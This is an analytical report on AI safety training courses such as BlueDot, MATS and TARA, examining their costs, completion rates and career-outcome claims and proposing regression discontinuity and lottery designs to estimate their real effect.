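The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, built an online course around a textbook by its director, Dan Hendrycks. Participants spend the last four weeks on projects, and the Center's *Featured Projects* lists winners from the spring and summer 2025 cohorts. One winning project dealt with how to help insiders make AI safer, and another with China's computing power. People who cannot commit to a cohort can read the textbook free online or take a shorter version of the course on Coursera. The Center's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* describes that version as three free modules on AI progress, the main risks and governance. AI Safety Hungary considered replacing BlueDot's curriculum with the Center's but decided against it.

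People who have finished an introductory course can look for supervised research that fits around a job. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* offers three-month remote projects with an experienced mentor, at 5 to 20 hours a week, and accepts people from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. Five hours a week is similar to a BlueDot course, but 20 hours is half a working week.

The Better Futures Fellowship is a free online course about how to make the future go well if humanity survives. It draws on research by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues at the Forethought Institute. The course takes about 45 to 65 hours over nine weeks, with five weeks of discussion and four of project work, and every participant must publish a project. Its organisers report 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over 11 rounds of various AI safety courses.

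Universities also sell courses. UCLA Extension's *AI Safety, Policy, and Ethics* starts at $1,050, takes at least 11 weeks and covers the ethical questions that BlueDot leaves out.

The table compares these programmes. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Course | Time | Meetings | Price | Content | Completion | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Collab, summer 2024 | about 2.4 hours' preparation a week, plus discussion | weekly, mostly online | – | alignment or governance | 38 of 60 who attended | about 25% planned to explore AI safety careers |
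| AI Safety Hungary, autumn 2024 | – | online | – | technical or policy introduction | 14 of 30 starters | – |
| AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government | 17.5 hours over 5 weeks | weekly at 9 am, online | – | AI policy for states and cities | – | – |
| TARA, 2025 | about 140 hours over 14 weeks | Saturdays, in person | A$150 returnable deposit | coding and research skills | 19 of 21 | 9 of 15 tracked had a fellowship or role within a year |
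| Better Futures Fellowship | 45–65 hours over 9 weeks | online | free | improving the long-term future | – | – |
| Introduction to ML Safety, 2022 | at least 40 hours over 8 weeks | weekly, mostly online | $1,000 paid to eligible finishers | machine learning safety | – | – |
| SPAR | about 65–260 hours over 3 months | remote, with a mentor | – | research project | – | – |
| UCLA Extension | at least 11 weeks | online | from $1,050 | ethics, safety and policy | – | – |

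TARA has the highest completion rate and the most useful career data. But its participants could already program, so its results are a poor guide to what a lawyer or civil servant would get from a weekly discussion group.

### Central or local delivery

Running a course takes up much of a local group's time. In *Your group needs all the help it can get*, AI Safety Hungary's founder, posting as gergo (2025), argued that a central team should take over the administration so that organisers could improve their own skills and run more ambitious projects. A busy member who could not spend ten hours a week leading a group might still facilitate one or two cohorts. The founder also wanted groups to get help with advertising, and acknowledged an interest as head of an organisation that provides it.

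Jones replied that BlueDot had tried supporting a few groups in this way. Adding a third party sometimes made more work than it saved, particularly on small courses. Groups wanted their own facilitators, different readings, translations or in-person meetings. If a facilitator fell ill or a room was unavailable, both the group and BlueDot had to deal with it. BlueDot's software made this harder because it was built for BlueDot's own courses. Jones thought most of the changes were unnecessary, but groups treated them as essential. Groups happy with a standard course could send their members to BlueDot. He recommended giving groups templates and simple tools they could use without help.

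In reply, gergo pointed out that AI Safety Collab had already coordinated fairly standard courses, and expected most groups to accept less choice in return for less work. Chris Leong, who had organised courses in Australia and New Zealand, agreed that far more people would volunteer to facilitate than to handle logistics. He had found scheduling painful even though it took few hours. He expected central help to suit national groups best and university groups least, because students on campus can easily meet in person.

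AI Safety Collab's later history supports both sides. It grew from 60 active participants to 236 people in groups within a year, which shows that many people were willing to take a shared course. But by 2026 it had dropped the choice of tracks and taken over applications, which fits Jones's view that customisation is what makes central support expensive. A local group that joins now mainly contributes recruits, facilitators and a community for people to join after the course.

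One argument for local courses is that BlueDot turns many applicants away. *Why not just send people to Bluedot* (gergo, 2025) listed its March 2025 acceptance rates as 28% for the 12-week alignment course and 47% for the governance one. BlueDot ran each of its longer courses only about once every three months, so people who missed a deadline could face a long wait. Jones had said that BlueDot sometimes overlooked good people who wrote poor applications, and accepted some only on their third or fourth attempt. Local organisers can also introduce people to nearby employers, and several AI safety organisations, including BlueDot, began as local groups.

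This argument is weaker for working professionals. The same post advises student organisers to send people over 30 to BlueDot if they would be the only professional in their cohort, and generally recommends BlueDot unless a local group can serve the person well. A student-run course may put off an experienced official, while a student who hears about it from a friend is more likely to forgive its faults.

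Dewi Erwan agreed with much of the post and said that BlueDot, then a team of six, would benefit from a serious rival. A researcher posting as Egg Syntax was less convinced, arguing that AI safety, apart from governance, is not a local problem, so people would do better to fill gaps in the field than to copy an existing organisation in another city. Another commenter supported local courses, saying that some people are very reluctant to take one online.

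They also disagreed about cost. According to gergo, AI Safety Collab had taught about 400 people by March 2025 for the price of a Zoom subscription, which made it more cost-effective than BlueDot. This comparison leaves out the volunteers' time. AIS Collab Germany estimated 9 to 10 hours of organisational work for each person who completed a course, which would cost £180 to £200 at the £20 an hour BlueDot paid Teaching Fellows in 2024. That is still well below the £550 per student BlueDot expected to spend that year, but BlueDot's budget also covered developing the materials that other groups use for free.

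Vasco Grilo, another commenter, thought the comparison should include how good participants' later research was and how much sooner they began it. He guessed that BlueDot had stronger participants and lower costs, so local courses would have to speed up careers considerably more to be worth the same money. Leong replied that groups at leading universities or in cities such as London, Washington and Brussels were the most likely to compete. He added that donors should ask what BlueDot would do with extra money and how promising its rejected applicants are.

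## What graduates did next, and how much the courses caused

BlueDot has followed up one course in detail, the alignment course of early 2022. The number of participants working on AI safety rose from 18 to 123 in about two years. BlueDot's later figures cover thousands more people, but it does not explain how it produced them. It also has not published a comparison with similar people who did not take a course, which it would need to estimate how much difference the courses made.

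### The 2022 alignment course

Dewi Erwan and a colleague ran the 2022 course from Cambridge Effective Altruism. They received 450 applications and offered 342 places, at a cost of £440 per student.

BlueDot's staff judged from application forms that 18 people (5%) were already working on AI safety when they got their places. The forms asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, experience in AI safety and career plans. Staff then searched online for each participant, checking LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people now worked roughly full-time on AI safety, which is 36% of 342, although BlueDot published it as 37%.

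Of the 105 people added, 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. In the survey, they said the course had helped them find good roles sooner and do better work in them. The other 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and had either planned a different career or made no plans. BlueDot believed that most of these 20 would not have been working in AI safety without the course, but in the conclusion of the same article it counted all 20 that way.

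Looking everyone up online is a good method because it covers people who ignore surveys, but it produces mistakes in both directions. Staff could easily miss a civil servant with no public profile, or mistake someone who blogs about AI safety at weekends for a full-time researcher. BlueDot has not published its rules for classifying people, the number who answered the survey, or how often the survey contradicted the online search. The staff doing the counting also had an interest in the result.

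The evidence for the two dates also differed. If some applicants were already working on AI safety but did not make this clear on the form, the starting figure of 18 is too low and the increase too large.

BlueDot reports prior interest only for people who entered the field, so it is unclear what share of those who arrived with no interest in an AI safety career changed direction. If 40 of the 342 arrived with no such interest, the 20 who changed direction were half of them, which would be remarkable. If 150 did, the 20 were only about one in eight.

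### What each added person cost

The course cost £440 for each of 342 people, or £150,480 in total. The cost per result depends on whose results BlueDot can credit to the course.

| People credited to the course | Number | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone added | 105 | about £1,430 |
| Everyone added who had no prior interest | 20 | about £7,520 |
| A bare majority of those with no prior interest | 11 | about £13,680 |

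The £1,430 figure assumes that none of the 105 would have entered the field without the course, which is very unlikely, since 85 of them were already planning to. The £7,520 figure assumes that the course caused all 20 of the less expected moves and none of the other 85, and that helping someone start sooner is worth nothing. The last row uses the smallest number that BlueDot's "most of the 20" could mean.

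If £440 was the cost for each person who started, the total may have been lower, because some of the 342 may never have joined a call. But the calculation leaves out everything that happened after the course. Someone who then spent three months on a paid fellowship cost far more than £440 to bring into the field, and the fellowship may have mattered more than the course.

### The later claims

BlueDot's public claims about careers have become less detailed as the courses have grown.

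| Date | Claim | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123 of the 342 people offered places in 2022 work roughly full-time on AI safety | online search and survey |
| 2025 | about 1,000 of about 5,000 people trained work in "high-impact jobs" | none given |
| April 2026 | "hundreds" of more than 7,000 people trained work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute | none given |
| November 2026 | 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months | none given |

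The 2025 figure comes from a BlueDot Impact job advert. In the same advert, BlueDot said it aimed to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles that year, as many as it had counted in all previous years combined. It does not appear to have published whether it met that goal.

BlueDot estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety, so if the 1,000 graduates in high-impact jobs all worked on AI safety, they would have made up about half the field. This is possible, because many people in the field have taken an introductory course, some of them after they were hired. But the 5,000 people trained included biosecurity students, so BlueDot probably also counted jobs outside AI safety.

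The 25% figure is harder to reconcile with the size of the field. A quarter of the more than 10,000 people BlueDot has trained would be over 2,500. Dewi Erwan put the whole full-time field at "two to three thousand people" in an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact, and many of those people never took a BlueDot course. Either "impactful roles" include much more than full-time AI safety work, or the 25% applies to a smaller group, such as recent graduates or survey respondents.

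A course's reported success rate depends heavily on whether it covers all graduates or only those who answered a survey. Suppose 1,000 people finish a course, 200 answer a survey six months later, and 50 of those have found a role. BlueDot could report that 25% of the graduates who replied had found a role, but it would know this of only 5% of all graduates.

BlueDot also doesn't say whether a role has to be a job. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, roughly as many as work in the field full-time. If a three-month fellowship counts as a role, graduates could reach 25% much more easily. "Land" suggests a new role, but BlueDot doesn't say how it treats someone who already worked at an AI company and changed teams there.

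An employer's name is weak evidence that a graduate works on AI safety. The profile on Impactpool lists hundreds of graduates at three well-known organisations, but Anthropic also employs salespeople and accountants, and not all of its researchers work on safety. MATS, a full-time fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, asked its alumni what they did as well as where, and three described their work as AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

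Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes in the field, including BlueDot. She used AI to find their published results and checked each figure herself. None of the 17 published a comparison group, and only two published the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She singled out BlueDot's 25% figure for having no definition, denominator or method, despite the organisation's large budget.

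BlueDot may know more than it has published, because a job advert for a Senior AI Governance Specialist at BlueDot lists tracking graduates' impact among the duties. The 25% figure would be useful to an applicant if BlueDot also published which courses and dates it covers, how many graduates BlueDot traced, and which roles were counted.

### Would they have entered the field anyway?

BlueDot chooses people who are already moving towards AI safety work, so many of its graduates would find such work without the course. Suppose it admits 100 people, and 20 of them would have found a role within six months on their own. If 25 do so after the course, BlueDot can truthfully report a rate of 25%, but the course has raised the rate by only five percentage points. A stricter admissions policy could raise the reported rate even if the teaching didn't improve.

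BlueDot's staff know about this problem. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run its AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so the organiser can never know which later steps the course caused. Thomas-Walters quotes this remark but disagrees with the "never", because other fields have ways of estimating such effects.

Outside events between the two dates of the 2022 follow-up could also have influenced participants' careers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which persuaded many people that AI was important. A year later, the British government set up its AI Safety Institute, which created jobs that had not existed when participants applied. These events could have influenced even the 20 people with no prior interest, who seem to be the best evidence for the course. Someone who planned a career in physics in January 2022 might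 have switched to AI safety after using ChatGPT, even without taking the course.

BlueDot could have tested this by searching online in the same way for the 108 applicants it turned down in 2022. They were probably weaker candidates on average, so the comparison would have overstated the course's effect. Even so, finding five of the 108 in AI safety would point to a very different conclusion from finding 30. Jones looked up a few rejected applicants in 2024, but that sample is too small and informal to serve as this comparison.

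Graduates' own opinions of how much a course helped are weaker evidence. They can only guess how the next two years would have gone without it. They may give the course too much credit out of gratitude, or too little because they have forgotten where they first heard of an idea or met a colleague. Survey wording can also make the answers hard to interpret. MATS reports that 78% of respondents said a publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the fellowship. "Possibly" could mean a one in ten chance, so the 78% is consistent with a large effect or quite a small one.

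If a graduate takes a job that would otherwise have gone to an equally good candidate, the course has helped the graduate without adding anyone to the field. Thomas-Walters found no evidence from any of the 17 programmes on whether this happens. The closest evidence she found came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. She suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who the other finalists were and what they would have done without the person they chose.

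### How missing replies can mislead

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people answered, a response rate of 46%. Of those, 78% were doing alignment research, either for an organisation (49%) or independently (29%). The share among all alumni could be quite different, because more than half didn't reply.

A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, so about 85 did not answer. The share of all alumni doing alignment work depends on what those 85 were doing.

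| Assumption about the 85 who did not answer | Share of all alumni in alignment work |
|---|---|
| None were in alignment work | 36% |
| They were half as likely to be as those who answered | 57% |
| They were just as likely to be | 78% |
| All were in alignment work | 90% |

A figure of 57% is quite plausible, though either extreme is unlikely. People who left the field have less reason to answer a survey about it and may find it awkward to say they left. Very busy researchers may not answer either, which would mean the true figure is higher.

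MATS at least published its response rate, so readers can make this calculation themselves. An internal analysis of the 123 replies to a later MATS survey, from 2025, describes the survey as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound on the fellowship's impact.

This problem affects BlueDot's 2022 follow-up less because staff also searched for people who had not replied. They probably relied much more on replies to judge why people had changed career, since LinkedIn profiles rarely give the reason for a new job.

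### Grants and other help

Graduates may also get money and personal help, which makes it harder to say what the course itself contributed. BlueDot offers Career Transition Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to work full-time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. It has awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants, according to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*. The average grant, about $63,000, is roughly a hundred times what BlueDot expected to spend per student in 2024.

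Recipients cannot keep a full-time or part-time job. They can use the money to produce research, test a possible career or fill a gap in their skills, but generally not to pay for a master's or PhD. They send BlueDot weekly updates, discuss their plans with a staff member, and may get introductions to experts and employers. If they find a full-time job, they return any unspent money. Applicants don't need to have taken a BlueDot course.

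As with its courses, BlueDot looks for grant applicants who are already moving into the field and can point to recent work. It asks what a grant would change, such as when the person starts, how ambitious the plan is, or how likely it is to happen, but does not require that the move be impossible without the money. This is a sensible way to choose recipients, but it means some of them would have changed career anyway. Someone who takes a course, gets a grant and then finds a job could also be counted as a success for both schemes, and BlueDot does not explain how it avoids this.

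The 84 Career Transition Grants are too few to explain most of the 25%. BlueDot has also made more than 1,300 smaller Rapid Grants, which could explain more of it if BlueDot counts grant-funded work as an impactful role, but BlueDot doesn't say whether it counts such work.

The effects of a course and a grant may depend on each other. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post about mid-career professionals, says, "The grant funds the transition; something else has to spark it." Alexandra Souly, for example, was a software engineer who worked on cloud automation at Microsoft. Coefficient Giving writes that a BlueDot course convinced her that AI safety was urgent, and that a separate grant from Coefficient Giving's career programme then let her quit her job and paid for a master's degree. She might not have applied for the grant without the course, or left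 Microsoft without the grant. Adding up the results that each organisation claims would count her twice.

### A chief executive who changed field

Milos Borenovic decided to leave his job before he took a BlueDot course. In BlueDot Impact's *Quitting FinTech for AI Safety*, he tells Dewi Erwan that he ran TradeCore, a financial technology company that had about 100 people at one stage. He had a PhD in electrical engineering and had used neural networks to locate devices in telecommunications networks. After ChatGPT came out, he became uneasy about where AI was going. He was especially convinced by Robert Miles's online videos, which explain AI safety to a general audience. He stepped down in 2023, partly because of AI and partly because the company had been hard to run.

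In 2024 Borenovic took BlueDot's alignment and governance courses, which he calls his "entrance door" to the field. He then tried to contribute alone, with a blog and a website that tracked AI risks. He met another participant through BlueDot, who introduced him to Mike McCormick of Halcyon Futures. McCormick introduced him to Lucid Computing, which develops ways to verify which AI systems are running in a data centre. Borenovic became its chief product officer.

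One BlueDot graduate says the course taught him about the field and led to the introductions that got him his job, but did not cause him to leave finance. A before-and-after count would still credit BlueDot with one career change, though he might have found similar work later without the course. He advises others to learn who is already working in the field before starting projects alone, and thinks talking to those people is the quickest way to learn.

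David Conrad, an Australian who ran a national chain of pet resorts, now helps develop Europe's supply of AI policy staff. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs More Generalists* attributes his move to burnout, the pandemic and a growing sense of responsibility. BlueDot chose him for a podcast about people who succeeded in changing field, so his story shows that such a move is possible but doesn't show how many participants tried and failed.

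### What employers want

Borenovic brought Lucid Computing twenty years of experience that no short course could have given him. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers have most trouble finding people like him. BlueDot staff talked to hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications, and most wanted people who could lead work independently from the start and who cared deeply about the risks from AI.

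BlueDot describes several typical candidates. A policy lead has worked directly with government and knows how to get a memo to the right person. A research lead has published in their field and managed projects from the first question to the final paper. An engineer has built reliable systems at a large technology company or a fast-moving start-up. Applicants who lack experience can sometimes make up for it with a few impressive projects, but not with a certificate.

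Few people have worked on AI safety for five years or more, so employers look for people who have done similar work elsewhere. These candidates mainly lack an understanding of the risks and of who is doing what about them. BlueDot recommends its AGI Strategy course to fill this gap, and reports that employers see the course as a strong sign of motivation. BlueDot has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. Most of these employers have fewer than 50 staff and pay less than large technology companies, so they want evidence that an applicant cares about more than the salary.

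Some employers gave the courses more credit in an outside survey, which Barnes and Benjamin Todd carried out for 80,000 Hours (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). Several of the 38 leaders said that, except in technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, enough knowledge of AI to be hired. 80,000 Hours sends many applicants to BlueDot, but the opinion came from employers.

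A lawyer or operations manager with a few years' experience may need only the course and a persuasive application. A software engineer who wants to do alignment research will probably need months of further practice, through a fellowship or a programme such as TARA. Barnes's respondents also advised applicants to publish their work and to meet people in the field, which is especially important in Washington.

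Employers had particular trouble finding people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, European citizens who understood AI, and good chiefs of staff. A course that helps someone with one of these backgrounds get hired could make a large difference, because the employer may have no equally good second choice. The review of hiring that Thomas-Walters cites also found shortages of senior mentors, experienced managers and grant-makers. With more than 2,000 research fellows expected to finish in 2026, helping one more junior researcher get a job is more likely to displace another candidate.

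Experienced people face obstacles that a course cannot remove, such as an employer's belief that former officials are too rigid for AI work. A reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety* who had spent more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, wrote that several people in the AI field had described former officials this way. The reader thought this was badly wrong about public health, where staff constantly have to deal with new problems on little information.

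### The value of starting sooner

Programme organisers reply that their work can matter even if people could have made the same career move without it. Ryan Kidd of MATS, responding to Thomas-Walters, said the fellowship's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. He expects AGI within a few years, so he thinks a researcher who starts a year earlier could do much more good than one who arrives just as the most important decisions have been made. BlueDot made a similar argument about the 85 people who had already wanted to enter the field in 2022.

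The argument is sound, and the time saved could add a lot to the value of the 2022 course. If the course brought each of the 85 people into the field three months earlier, it produced about 21 extra years of work, at a cost of about £7,080 per year. If it brought each of them in a year earlier, it produced 85 extra years at about £1,770 per year. These figures are only examples, because BlueDot has not published how much time people saved. They also assume that the 85 were not just following the plans they arrived with.

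Thomas-Walters agrees that speed has value but wants separate evidence for it. The time from an application to a first job is easy to measure, and organisers could compare it between people they accepted and similar people they rejected. At present they mostly rely on what alumni report. In the 2024 MATS survey, 10% said the fellowship had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

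Others who replied to Thomas-Walters pointed out further benefits that a count of new jobs would miss. A programme can introduce people who later start an organisation together, or steer an experienced manager away from junior research and into a more suitable role. It can also save employers time by identifying good candidates. Thomas-Walters accepted this last point and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person.

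Kidd thought an independent study by a capable team would be best, but that few evaluators know enough about AI safety to judge which results matter. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing its findings, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. BlueDot is one of them, so its main funder may have better evidence than people deciding whether to take a course, who have to rely on what BlueDot publishes.

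### Comparing people on either side of the line

BlueDot could use past applications to estimate the effect of its courses, by comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. This method, called regression discontinuity, wouldn't require any change to admissions decisions.

Suppose BlueDot scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone with 60 or more. Someone who scores 61 is probably much like someone who scores 59. Eighteen months later, researchers find out who works full-time on AI safety and plot the share at each score. The share will rise with score even if the course has no effect, because stronger applicants are more likely to get these jobs anyway. But if the share is 12% just below 60 and 18% just above it, the jump of six percentage points is an estimate of the effect of admission.

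The method works best when small differences in score mean little. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who revisited his early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average barely changed, but individual ratings typically changed by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and he had at first rated one of the two best performers below average. BlueDot's ratings also predicted little about how participants did on the March 2024 course. Unreliable ratings make it harder to choose people, but they help here because they suggest that applicants near the cutoff are very similar.

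BlueDot's cutoff score only partly determines admission, because staff also consider other information. Reaching a score of 60 might raise an applicant's chance of admission from 30% to 70%, for example, instead of from zero to 100%. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the jump in outcomes at the cutoff by the jump in the chance of admission. If the share working in AI safety rises by 2.4 percentage points and the chance of admission rises by 40, the estimated effect of admission is 2.4 divided by 0.4, or six percentage points. This only works if staff do not adjust scores to get favoured applicants over the cutoff.

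Most programmes in the audit are too small to run the study alone. MATS has about 60 fellows in a round by Thomas-Walters's count and ARENA about 30, so she recommends combining data from several programmes. BlueDot received more than 1,000 applications for a single course in 2024 and has grown a lot since, so it could probably run the study by itself.

Rejected applicants can still read BlueDot's course material for free, join a local group, or apply again next month. The study would therefore estimate the effect of getting a place in a particular round, with its discussions and contacts, compared with whatever people do after a rejection. If many rejected applicants take the course later, the difference will shrink even if the course works well.

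Several people who replied to Thomas-Walters objected instead that they expected a few outstanding participants to account for most of a programme's value, and that such people are never near the admission cutoff. She answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the course may make more difference to a borderline applicant. Neither side has data on this. A study of borderline applicants would show whether BlueDot should admit more people like them, but not whether the course is worth running for the strongest applicants.

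BlueDot would also have to deal with privacy, because it would be using applications for a course to study people's careers. Thomas-Walters recommends asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legal justification, removing names before the analysis, and adding a consent box to future application forms.

### Drawing lots among borderline applicants

A lottery would show more clearly how much the courses caused. BlueDot could admit everyone it was confident about, reject everyone who was clearly unsuitable, and choose at random among the rest. The borderline applicants who were admitted would then differ only by chance from those who were rejected, so researchers could attribute any large difference in their later careers to the offer of a place. Growth in the field would not distort the result, because it would affect both groups equally.

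Suppose 1,000 borderline applicants enter a lottery for 500 places. Eighteen months later, 100 of those offered a place (20%) work in AI safety, compared with 75 of those who missed out (15%). The best estimate is that the offer raised the share working in AI safety by five percentage points, or 25 people. Comparing only participants' jobs before and after the course could have put the effect as high as 100 people.

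Even a study of this size would leave the true effect uncertain, anywhere from almost nothing to almost ten points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect, BlueDot would need about 900 people in each group. It could probably find them within about a year, since it trained roughly 4,000 people in 2026 and a quarter of participants in March 2024 came from the borderline "neutral" category. With a smaller study, BlueDot might find no clear difference and wrongly conclude that the course does not work.

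Kidd objected to a lottery at MATS because its mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing the strongest fellows. BlueDot would lose less from a lottery, because it pays its facilitators and an extra place costs little. A draw announced in advance would at least treat borderline applicants equally, though it can still seem unfair to someone who misses out by chance. BlueDot already rejects some good applicants by mistake. It could also promise the losers a place a year later, but it would then have only a year to compare the two groups.

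BlueDot would need to trace accepted and rejected applicants equally well. People who got a place have a reason to stay in touch, but rejected applicants may ignore an email. One commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 to answer a survey. Offering this to all 1,800 people across both groups would cost at most $90,000, a small sum for an organisation that has raised $71 million. Staff could look up anyone who still did not reply.

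The people checking LinkedIn profiles should not know who was offered a place, since they might otherwise give graduates the benefit of the doubt. Thomas-Walters also recommends publishing the definition of success and the planned analysis before anyone sees the results, which would require BlueDot to decide first what it means by an impactful role.
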